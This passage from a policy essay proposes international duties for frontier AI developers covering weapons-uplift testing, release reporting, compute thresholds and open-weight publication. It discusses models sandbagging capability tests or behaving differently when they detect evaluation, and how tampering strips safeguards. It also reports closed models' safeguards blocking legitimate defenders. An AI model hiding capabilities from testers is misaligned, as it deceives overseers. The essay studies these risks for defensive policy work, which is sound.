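Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, but at present they depend on them for access to models. The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology. It has no legal power to demand a model and isn't asking for that power. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" but wants to help industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

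Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can test open-weight models without an agreement, and it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the model's release.

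According to the same page, the centre is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That would be hard to reconcile with enforcing an international duty against American companies. There are also doubts about the centre's political independence. An Associated Press report in November, carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026), said the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

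The White House has arranged more testing for hacking than for CBRN weapons. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The White House finalised this voluntary scheme in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House accord of 29 September, which includes independent audits, is also voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), but not Amazon, which ran the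 largest of the three uplift trials. Neither the scheme nor the accord lets officials require a test for CBRN risks.

### How testing goes wrong

Thirty days is enough for question sets, agent tasks and many jailbreak attempts, but the laboratory trial took eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended. Developers can't run such a trial for every release, so the guidance should require one periodically, perhaps yearly, with quicker tests in between. If those tests showed that a new model was clearly more capable than the one in the last trial, the developer could no longer rely on the old result.

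Cheap tests become saturated, however. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can't be used to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Gupta and colleagues now regard expert-level instruction as normal for a model rather than exceptional. A high score on a saturated test is still a warning, even if a developer might want to drop the test as uninformative. The guidance should therefore count the test as failed unless a harder one shows that the model is safe. Some developers already work this way. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they couldn't rule out danger.

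Testers have reason to keep questions about weapons secret, because a good question can itself reveal useful information, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. In the American cyber scheme, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as outside assessors, because they have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Its proposal would suit weapons tests too.

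Sharing tests between countries is harder because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed parties to help other states make nuclear weapons, and sharing detailed nuclear test questions might provide such help. States could keep those questions secret but publish how they run the tests, including the number of participants and the limits they apply.

A test before release may also come too late. Companies use new models internally before selling them, and AISI warned in an October paper that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and includes a section on the company's review before internal use. An unreleased model may have no safeguards against a thief or a dishonest employee, so developers should complete the capability test before wide internal use. The test of the public safeguards can wait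 until shortly before release.

It has become more common for models to tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported in February, and this is the problem with the least certain solution. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on the institute's own pre-release tests and warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

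A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. One of Anthropic's measures counts only the cases where internal signs of test awareness seem to have shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

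These figures come from tests of behaviour, not of weapons knowledge. Under the weapons duty, a model might deliberately do badly in a capability test, or refuse more reliably in a safeguard test than it does with real users. Either would make it look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Uplift trials are probably less vulnerable to a model recognizing a test and holding back, since a novice's question about why some cells died looks much like any other student's. For other tests, Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models itself, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings. Its argument concerns loss of control but also applies to weapons. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it. Testers with deeper access could look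 for signs that the model suspects a test, or fine-tune it briefly on similar questions. If its score then jumped, it had probably been holding back.

### A test, a report or permission

The three possible clauses differ mainly in who finds out about a bad result and who can act on it.

| Clause | What the government knows before release | Who decides on release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
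| Test only | Nothing, unless it asks | The developer | A developer can find a danger and release the model anyway |
| Report to the state | The results | The developer, unless the state can object | Someone in government must understand the report |
| State permission | The results, and whatever else it demands | The government | Delay, and power that a government can misuse |

A clause that required only a test would add little, since most large developers test already. Requiring the government's permission before release would protect the public most if the regulator were competent and honest. But approval could take longer than developing the next model. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. A government could also refuse permission to a national champion's competitors,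 or grant permission in return for censorship. And a state with no one able to judge the tests would have to approve or refuse models without knowing whether they were safe.

The best choice is to require developers to submit a report and then observe a waiting period, during which the state can object. If it doesn't, the developer may release the model. Many countries review large company mergers this way. An overstretched authority could concentrate on the worrying reports, though a negligent one could let every model through by doing nothing. The US government might also find this easier to accept than licensing, since its own cyber scheme already gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days.

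The refusal duty already requires independent tests of the safeguards, so this paragraph has to add the capability test, the report and the power to object:

> All States shall require frontier developers to test, before wide internal use, how much each new model without safeguards could help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. States shall also require developers to report these results and those of the safeguard tests to a national authority at least 30 days before release, and to withhold any model to which that authority objects because of the risk of such weapons.

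The guidance would set the uplift limit for each type of weapon, and developers would have to show that their models fall below it. A developer that couldn't show this could still release its model, but only with the strongest safeguards, and only vetted customers could use the model without them.

A full 30-day wait for every minor update would be excessive. The guidance could shorten it when inexpensive tests show that a new version is no more capable than the last. The developer would still have to repeat the safeguard tests, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals.

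## Deciding which developers are bound, including those that publish weights

The draft duties to block weapons requests, verify customers and test before release all apply to "frontier developers", but the drafts don't define the term. If each state could write its own definition, a government could exempt its only developer. A common definition also has to cover companies that operate in several countries and companies that publish their models' weights (the trained parameters). Training compute is the best measure for deciding who must test a model for dangers, and the test results should decide who must add safeguards.

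### Computing power, revenue and capability

The EU starts from training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. This can happen before training ends, because companies plan their compute use in advance. The developer can then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission assesses the risk before they are applied. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

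California's threshold is ten times higher. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue test spares start-ups some expense, and anyone with a company's accounts can check whether it applies. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions from investors and hardly any customers could train the world's most capable model and owe only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in the same law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

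A fixed compute line also becomes less useful with time, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take, after *t* months,

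10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8)

A capability that takes just enough training compute to cross California's line today would take only about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's line, in about 27 months, and a little later it would fall below both lines. The estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the time it takes the required compute to halve is five to 14 months, so the date could be anywhere from 17 months to almost four years away. The estimate is also based on general skill with language rather than knowledge of weapons.

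Specialised models are already a problem for compute thresholds. The protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold, but researchers have argued that the EU should treat it as posing a systemic risk.

Measuring capability directly avoids these problems, but a duty to prevent weapons misuse needs a fixed threshold, such as the uplift limits in the guidance on testing. The EU asks whether a model matches "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. A rising threshold makes little sense for weapons, because a model that can guide a novice through growing a virus in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it is far behind the best models and could fall outside the rule.

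But a rule based only on capability would be circular, since nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. A developer could avoid the duty by skipping the tests. The text should therefore apply a compute threshold first and a capability threshold second. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or trains a biology model of any size on data about dangerous pathogens, would have to run the cheaper capability tests. Developers would have to apply the strongest safeguards and customer checks only if they couldn't show that their model was below the uplift limit. Revenue could still determine how often a company files reports, or whether the state pays for its tests.

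Experts should be able to change the compute figure without a new Security Council vote. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria would suit the international guidance too.

### A small company with a large model

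Suppose a Montreal company with 60 employees and $20 million in revenue trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is five times the EU's compute threshold and half of California's.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the model reaches the EU market | Notification, then all of Article 55, unless the Commission accepts that the model is not among the most advanced |
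| California, all frontier developers | No, because the model is below 10²⁶ | Nothing |
| California, large frontier developers | No, because of both compute and revenue | Nothing |
| Compute first, then capability | Yes | Capability tests, then safeguards that depend on the results |

If the company later uses another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and California's lighter duties apply. The company must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report covering details such as the model's intended uses and languages. It still doesn't have to publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk. If a technology giant bought the company, the giant's revenue would count and the heavier duties would apply, although the model would be as dangerous as before.

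### Which state owes the duty

Suppose the Montreal company runs its model on a Japanese cloud company's servers in Malaysia, and most of its users are in Brazil. The wording "All States shall require frontier developers" doesn't specify which of the four governments should regulate the company. Each could reasonably leave it to the others, or all four could demand separate tests.

A duty based on establishment would make Canada responsible because the company is there. Canada can question the engineers, seize documents and stop a release before anyone has the model. Its rules would also protect people everywhere, which matters because someone in Brazil could use the model to plan an attack in Portugal. But a company could move to a country with a weak regulator, as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. The text should define establishment by where a company's leaders and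 researchers work, as well as where it is registered.

A duty based on the market served would make Brazil responsible. The EU uses this approach, and its rules apply to developers wherever they are based. According to the Commission's guidelines, if another business builds a foreign model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer is responsible for the model unless it clearly excluded the EU market. If the developer did exclude it, that business becomes responsible instead, so the regulator always has someone to pursue. But a market-based duty protects people only from models sold in that market, and it depends on the developer caring about its sales there.

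The best arrangement gives the main duty to the state of establishment and smaller ones to the others:

| State | Connection | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The developer works there | Apply all the duties, receive the test report and object to an unsafe release |
| Malaysia | The servers are there | Enforce orders against the servers if Canada asks, or if Canada fails to act |
| Japan | The cloud company is based there | Make the cloud company check customers when it resells access |
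| Brazil | The users are there | Help to investigate misuse, and set stricter rules if it wishes |

Canada's test results should count in the other three countries, so that the company doesn't have to run an eight-week laboratory trial four times. For cases where two states both want to act, the text could copy the OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention. Under that convention, if one party with overlapping jurisdiction asks, the parties must consult on which of them should prosecute.

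### Companies that modify another developer's model

Many companies fine-tune someone else's large model rather than train their own. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as the developer of a new model only if its changes are significant, which as a rule of thumb means they took more than a third of the compute used for the original. For the Montreal model, a third would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that exceeded this would have to notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure uses a third of the EU's general threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. California's definition also appears to exclude companies that make only small changes, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required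 computing power.

The one-third rule protects thousands of businesses that adapt models for customer service or translation, but it is the wrong test for weapons risks because a small amount of further training can undo much of a model's refusal training, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023. Someone who used 10²² FLOP to do this to the Montreal model would have used 0.02% of the original compute and would have no developer obligations under EU rules.

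A weapons duty should depend on the effect of a modification. A company that offers a modified model to others should owe the safeguard duties if its changes weaken a safeguard or add dangerous capability, however little compute they took. If the company fine-tunes the model through an API, the original developer still controls the weights and should share responsibility. The Commission similarly suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may determine who counts as the modifier.

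Once the original developer publishes a model's weights, whoever modifies the model may be an anonymous hobbyist whom regulators will never find. So before publishing, the developer has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

### What survives when the weights are public

The refusal duty has little effect once a developer publishes a model's weights, because whoever runs the model can train away its refusals and leave out the classifiers and monitoring that a hosted service would have. Some developers hardly try to make their models refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that it refused none of them. A model that refuses none of these tasks isn't distinguishing between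 requests, though even a perfect safeguard wouldn't refuse them all, because legitimate researchers ask such questions too.

Developers that publish weights also can't keep verifying their customers, because someone who downloads a file isn't a continuing customer. The EU's guidelines let developers verify users before a download and still call a model open source, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Licences may also restrict dangerous uses. These measures can slow the first downloads, but once one person reposts the file, others can get it without being verified, and someone making a weapon will ignore the licence.

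Companies that host open-weight models for others can take on part of the verification duty. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many people who want to use such a model will therefore rent access from a host, which can run classifiers and check customers as the developer would. But this protection doesn't last, because models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

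Testing before release still works, and the gap between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights may be a convenient time for it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could still block requests, ban users or decide not to publish the weights. The British and American testing institutes used a similar interval in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights. The institutes had no power to delay publication, and the assessment covered hacking rather than weapons.

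Publishing weights should therefore count as a separate release under the duty to test, with its own report and 30-day wait, even if the public has been using the model through an API for months. Once the weights are published, a regulator can order the company to take the file down, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The tests also have to measure what the model can do once someone has tampered with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before it published them in August 2025. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had already judged to be below its "high" danger level. In biology it may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models. These results contributed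 to OpenAI's decision to publish. This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model, but an outside tester should repeat it.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards that stay in the model after publication. The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats and did as well as the others on other subjects. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had mostly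 failed within a few dozen steps.

This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is far less than 1% of the models' original training data, and a well-funded group could use far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects more against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against a trained microbiologist with access to journals.

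Filtering training data may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects. Filtering reduced medical ability more as models grew. In the largest models they tested, which were still far smaller than frontier models, it set back medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

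A training-data filter will always miss some dangerous documents, and a large model may learn a lot from a few. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate group of parameters during training, so they could delete those parameters afterwards. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when the knowledge had been removed from a finished model. The experiments used small models, so nobody knows yet whether the method works at full scale. If it does, a developer could publish the weights of the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted biologists.

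Results for safeguards added after training are more discouraging. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated tampering and reported that its safeguards withstood long attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the tests could make such defences look far weaker. Specialised biology models raise similar doubts. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, but Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training restored some of the missing ability.

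No method is proven enough to be named in a legal duty, but a duty to test the model after tampering would favor whichever method works. A developer that filtered its training data could publish the weights if the filtering held up under tampering, but not otherwise. Developers would have to plan for this early, because removing documents from the data after training means training the model again.

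### How much time a duty on closed models would buy

A drafter could exempt developers of open-weight models and bind only developers of closed models, who keep the weights private. How much this would achieve depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
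| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

These figures may make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. None of these sources measures the gap for biological weapons. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on its biology tasks, but a result for one model is weak evidence.

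For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release, it scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. The index measures general ability, so Kimi may still be weaker in biology. If it isn't, Fable 5's safeguards kept that level of help with biology from the public for about five months.

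A five-month lead over open-weight models can help defenders who use it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the organisations that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 software flaws before a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months later. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the dates aren't in dispute. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes, since five months is enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders but seldom enough to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.

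An international text has to cover both closed and open-weight models. A duty on closed models alone would only postpone the problem by some months, until open-weight models caught up. It would also give a developer with weak safeguards a reason to publish its weights, since publishing would release it from the duty. Limits on the best closed models are still useful, because each new generation is more dangerous than the last and the delay applies to each in turn. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the narrowing gap between open-weight and closed models that such limits no longer serve a purpose.

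### The case for openness

Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, defended open models at the Security Council's September meeting. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his staff turned to closed models for help, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. The staff used a version of GLM-5.2 instead. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," Delangue told the Council. He worried that defenders may have weaker AI than their attackers, and that a handful of companies and countries may have far better AI than anyone else.

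Delangue has a commercial interest, since open models are the business of his company, Hugging Face. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face Deal Highlights the Dangers of Open-Weight Models*, Mallaby and Patterson discussed Nvidia's large offer for it that same month. His opponents have interests too. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, as calling a future dominated by open weights "a dystopian hellscape".

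The worry about concentrated power stands whatever Delangue's motives are. Xinhua reports that Yoshua Bengio, who wants licensing for frontier AI, also named concentration of power as one of its three major threats. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) argues in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that closed models cost too much for most countries and leave control in too few hands. A government that relies on a foreign API can lose access overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June. Scientists also need open weights, without which they could not have studied whether filtering survives tampering.

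These are good reasons to keep most models open, but they are weaker for a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. In Delangue's example, the defenders needed the same skills as the attackers and needed them within hours. Few people need unrestricted help with dangerous pathogens that quickly, and a developer can give trusted access to those who do. Openness also doesn't spread power evenly if it gives one person the means to kill thousands.

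Whether developers may publish a model's weights should depend on whether the model exceeds a set threshold in testing. Developers would have to keep the weights of any model above the threshold private and serve it with safeguards. They could publish other models freely, and the duty could include this permission in its text, which would help to win over China.

As with the scale for jailbreaks, the baseline for this threshold should exclude other AI models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with other open-weight models, but this kind of comparison lets the danger grow in small steps. If each release may help 10% more than the best model already available, ten releases could all pass while the help grew to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times, its starting level. A baseline without AI prevents this. Its drawback is that once someone has published a dangerous model, others would have to withhold similar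 ones for little benefit, which is why OpenAI's comparison seems reasonable.

### A text for the scope of the duty

The operative paragraph could read:

> Each State shall apply these duties to every developer that works in its territory and whose model exceeds the computing threshold in the guidance or belongs to a category of specialised models listed there. The duties shall apply wherever the model's servers and users are. States shall apply the safeguard duties to anyone who weakens a model's safeguards, or increases its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then offers the modified model to others. States shall prohibit developers from publishing a model's parameters unless independent tests show that its help with such weapons stays below the limit in the guidance. The tests shall include attempts to remove the model's safeguards and restore missing knowledge.

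The guidance would start the computing threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and list the smaller duties of states where the servers or cloud companies are based. It would also need to specify how much effort testers must put into tampering. A few hours of tampering would prove little, but almost any safeguard would fail against testers with an unlimited budget, because they could in effect train a new model. A sensible level is what a small, skilled group could afford, and it should rise as computing gets cheaper.

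Under this text, the Montreal company would have to test its model, and could publish the weights if the tampered version stayed below the limit. Any dangerous model published before the duty takes effect will stay available, because the text can't affect weights that are already public.

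## Checking that states carry out the duty

A government could copy all of these paragraphs into national law and never enforce them. The committee that monitors Resolution 1540 would be unlikely to find out, because it relies mainly on what states report about their own laws. Relying on such reports would be a serious weakness for AI, where nearly everything depends on how a few governments treat their own developers. Those governments should have to let other states regularly review how well their rules work. For other governments, a short yearly declaration would usually be enough.

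### How the committee follows Resolution 1540

A state first sends the 1540 Committee a national report on the measures it has taken or plans to take. The committee's experts enter these in a matrix, a form with a field for each element of the resolution, and add what they find in other official sources. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, an X means the committee has found evidence of a relevant measure, a question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means there is too little evidence. The committee agrees on the contents with the state and publishes the matrix only if the state consents.

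States can also ask for help in a formal note to the committee's chair, a national report or a national action plan, according to UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute. The committee passes requests on to governments and organisations that have offered assistance. It also reviews progress worldwide, and completed comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022.

### What the committee cannot do

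The committee doesn't investigate states, and it describes the matrix as "not a tool for measuring compliance". An X in the matrix doesn't mean that a state has fully met an obligation. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* adds that the committee's Group of Experts has no mandate to approach a state unprompted or to suggest how best to carry out the resolution. The committee also has no common method for assessing risks, so states tend to work on whatever they already care about or can easily get help with.

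The experts also depend on the 15 governments on the committee, any of which can block their proposals. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) reports that the United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia wants them to work under the committee's strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The UK government's *The UK reaffirms its commitment to working with all Council members* (2025) called such objections "actively counterproductive". By March 2026 the group had only six of its nine experts, and the committee had no chair.

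These disputes slow even routine work. The committee failed to agree on a work programme for 2025 after six revisions. The 2026 programme passed on the first draft, partly because the British diplomats who wrote it avoided subjects that might cause disagreement, as one of them told UNODA.

The most worrying example for AI comes from export controls. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide for states. The committee approved its first guide 14 years later, in September 2025, and states are free to ignore it. All the AI duties drafted so far rely on technical guidance that experts can update quickly, so the text should assign that guidance to a body other than the committee.

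Some of these weaknesses were obvious early on. *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007), from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, recommended a longer mandate, a fund to help states comply, independent long-term experts, and the power to ask each state for specific information. The committee now has a longer mandate, and UNODA runs a trust fund, but the experts are no more independent than before.

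### The record in numbers

By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent in a first report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Security Council* (2025). UNICRI's *UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024) shows that the number of states that had never reported fell from 17 in 2016 to eight in 2022 and has stayed there. But many reports are old, such as Liberia's latest, which dates from 2013. In August 2025, the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reported that only two states had sent additional information since March 2024.

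| Measure of progress | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| States that have sent a first report | 185 of 193 | November 2025 |
| States with a named contact for the committee | 157 | March 2026 |
| Voluntary action plans | 48, from 39 states | November 2025 |
| Requests for matching with a helper | 33, from 24 states | June 2025 |
| Governments and organisations offering help | 46 and 20 | November 2025 |
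| Possible nuclear measures recorded | 61% | 2022 |
| Possible chemical measures recorded | 58% | 2022 |
| Possible biological measures recorded | 50% | 2022 |

The BWC ISU (2022), the small office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, quoted the percentages from a background paper for the 2022 review. Biological controls come last, although the evidence that AI helps with misuse is strongest in biology. One likely reason is that large agencies help states write their laws under the nuclear and chemical treaties, while the biological convention has only this office.

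The percentages are hard to interpret because a state may have a good law that it never reported, or an X for a law that nobody applies. Some states still have no national export-control laws. UNODA reports that six of the 11 members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group, have them, 22 years after the Council required export controls.

The eight states that never reported have arguably broken no rule. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Council only "calls upon" states to report. An AI resolution should make reporting compulsory.

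### A few important states and many others

If the committee added AI to its matrix, an average across countries would be nearly useless for checking compliance with the duty. Suppose 185 states passed perfect laws on misuse safeguards, but the other eight were the ones with frontier developers. Then 96% of states would comply, but their laws would cover no frontier developer.

The other states still matter because some host data centres or cloud companies that foreign developers use, and any of them could become a haven for a developer avoiding its own regulator. But they don't need a testing institute. Each could declare once a year whether any covered developer works in its territory and which companies there rent out computing on a large scale. Each would also need a law that takes effect if a developer arrives, and an official who can act quickly when another state asks for help enforcing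 an order against a server.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, similarly suspends most of its inspection procedures for states with very little nuclear material until they acquire more or decide to build a facility. Copying this approach would spare most governments the expense without creating a permanent exemption for havens.

Even so, some states would need help, and Resolution 1540's system for providing it is underused. By the committee's figures, 66 governments and organisations offer assistance, but only 24 states had asked to be matched with a helper. Another 11 had asked the committee for help just to write a report or an action plan. More states probably need help than ask for it, because a state has to describe in detail what it wants, which is difficult for a ministry with nobody who knows the subject. The Stimson Center cites a survey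 that reached the contacts of 105 states. Only 34 replied, and many of them found reporting difficult or were unsure what their role was.

Help seems to work better when it is organised around one country. In April 2026 a German-funded workshop in Costa Rica brought together more than 40 officials and others from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to work on a national plan. UNODA has also proposed a project for small island states, which have little money and few specialists. For AI, a regional office could send every government a model law and a declaration form without waiting for a request. If a developer moved to a country with no testers, that country could ask another state's institute to run the tests and still decide for itself whether to allow release.

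### Judging results as well as laws

At the export-control forum in Manila, officials repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists alone can no longer show whether a system works. The best figures on whether rules produce results come from efforts against money laundering. In a 2022 report on compliance with its standards, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) found that 52% of the countries it had assessed had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9% were achieving the intended results.

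FATF can measure that difference because it rates laws and results separately. The G7 set it up in 1989, outside the UN and without a treaty, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries read a state's laws, then visit to question its regulators, police and banks. They rate the laws against 40 recommendations and the results against 11 goals, such as getting banks to report suspicious customers. FATF publishes the report and puts countries with serious failings on one of two public lists.

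There is good evidence that listing changes countries' laws and hurts their economies. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse finds that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime, partly because banks elsewhere treated a listing as a warning. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that being put on the milder list reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Neither finding shows that money laundering has fallen.

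Losses on that scale are also what critics of the system mainly object to. A poor country can lose investment over failings that do little harm abroad, and has to spend its officials' scarce time getting off the list. In October 2024 FATF agreed to concentrate on its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors, and to list the least developed countries only if they posed a significant risk. An AI review could go further and leave out every state without a covered developer.

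FATF has been less effective against powerful countries. A listing frightens small countries because banks in large ones act on it. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on company ownership but never listed it, partly because the country's other ratings were good. This is the central difficulty for AI, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which few governments are in a position to punish.

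A milder penalty might work better. If countries normally accepted each other's tests, they could stop accepting those of a country that did badly in its review. Its developers would then have to test again wherever they wanted to sell, which would give them a reason to want a competent regulator at home. The penalty would have little effect on a company that sold only in its own country.

A text could combine the two systems:

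> Each State shall declare every year whether any developer covered by these duties works in its territory, and which companies there provide computing on the scale set out in the guidance. A State where such developers work shall accept a review every two years by experts from other States, who shall assess how effectively it enforces these duties and publish their findings. Other States may refuse to recognise the test results of a State that rejects a review or is found to enforce the duties poorly.

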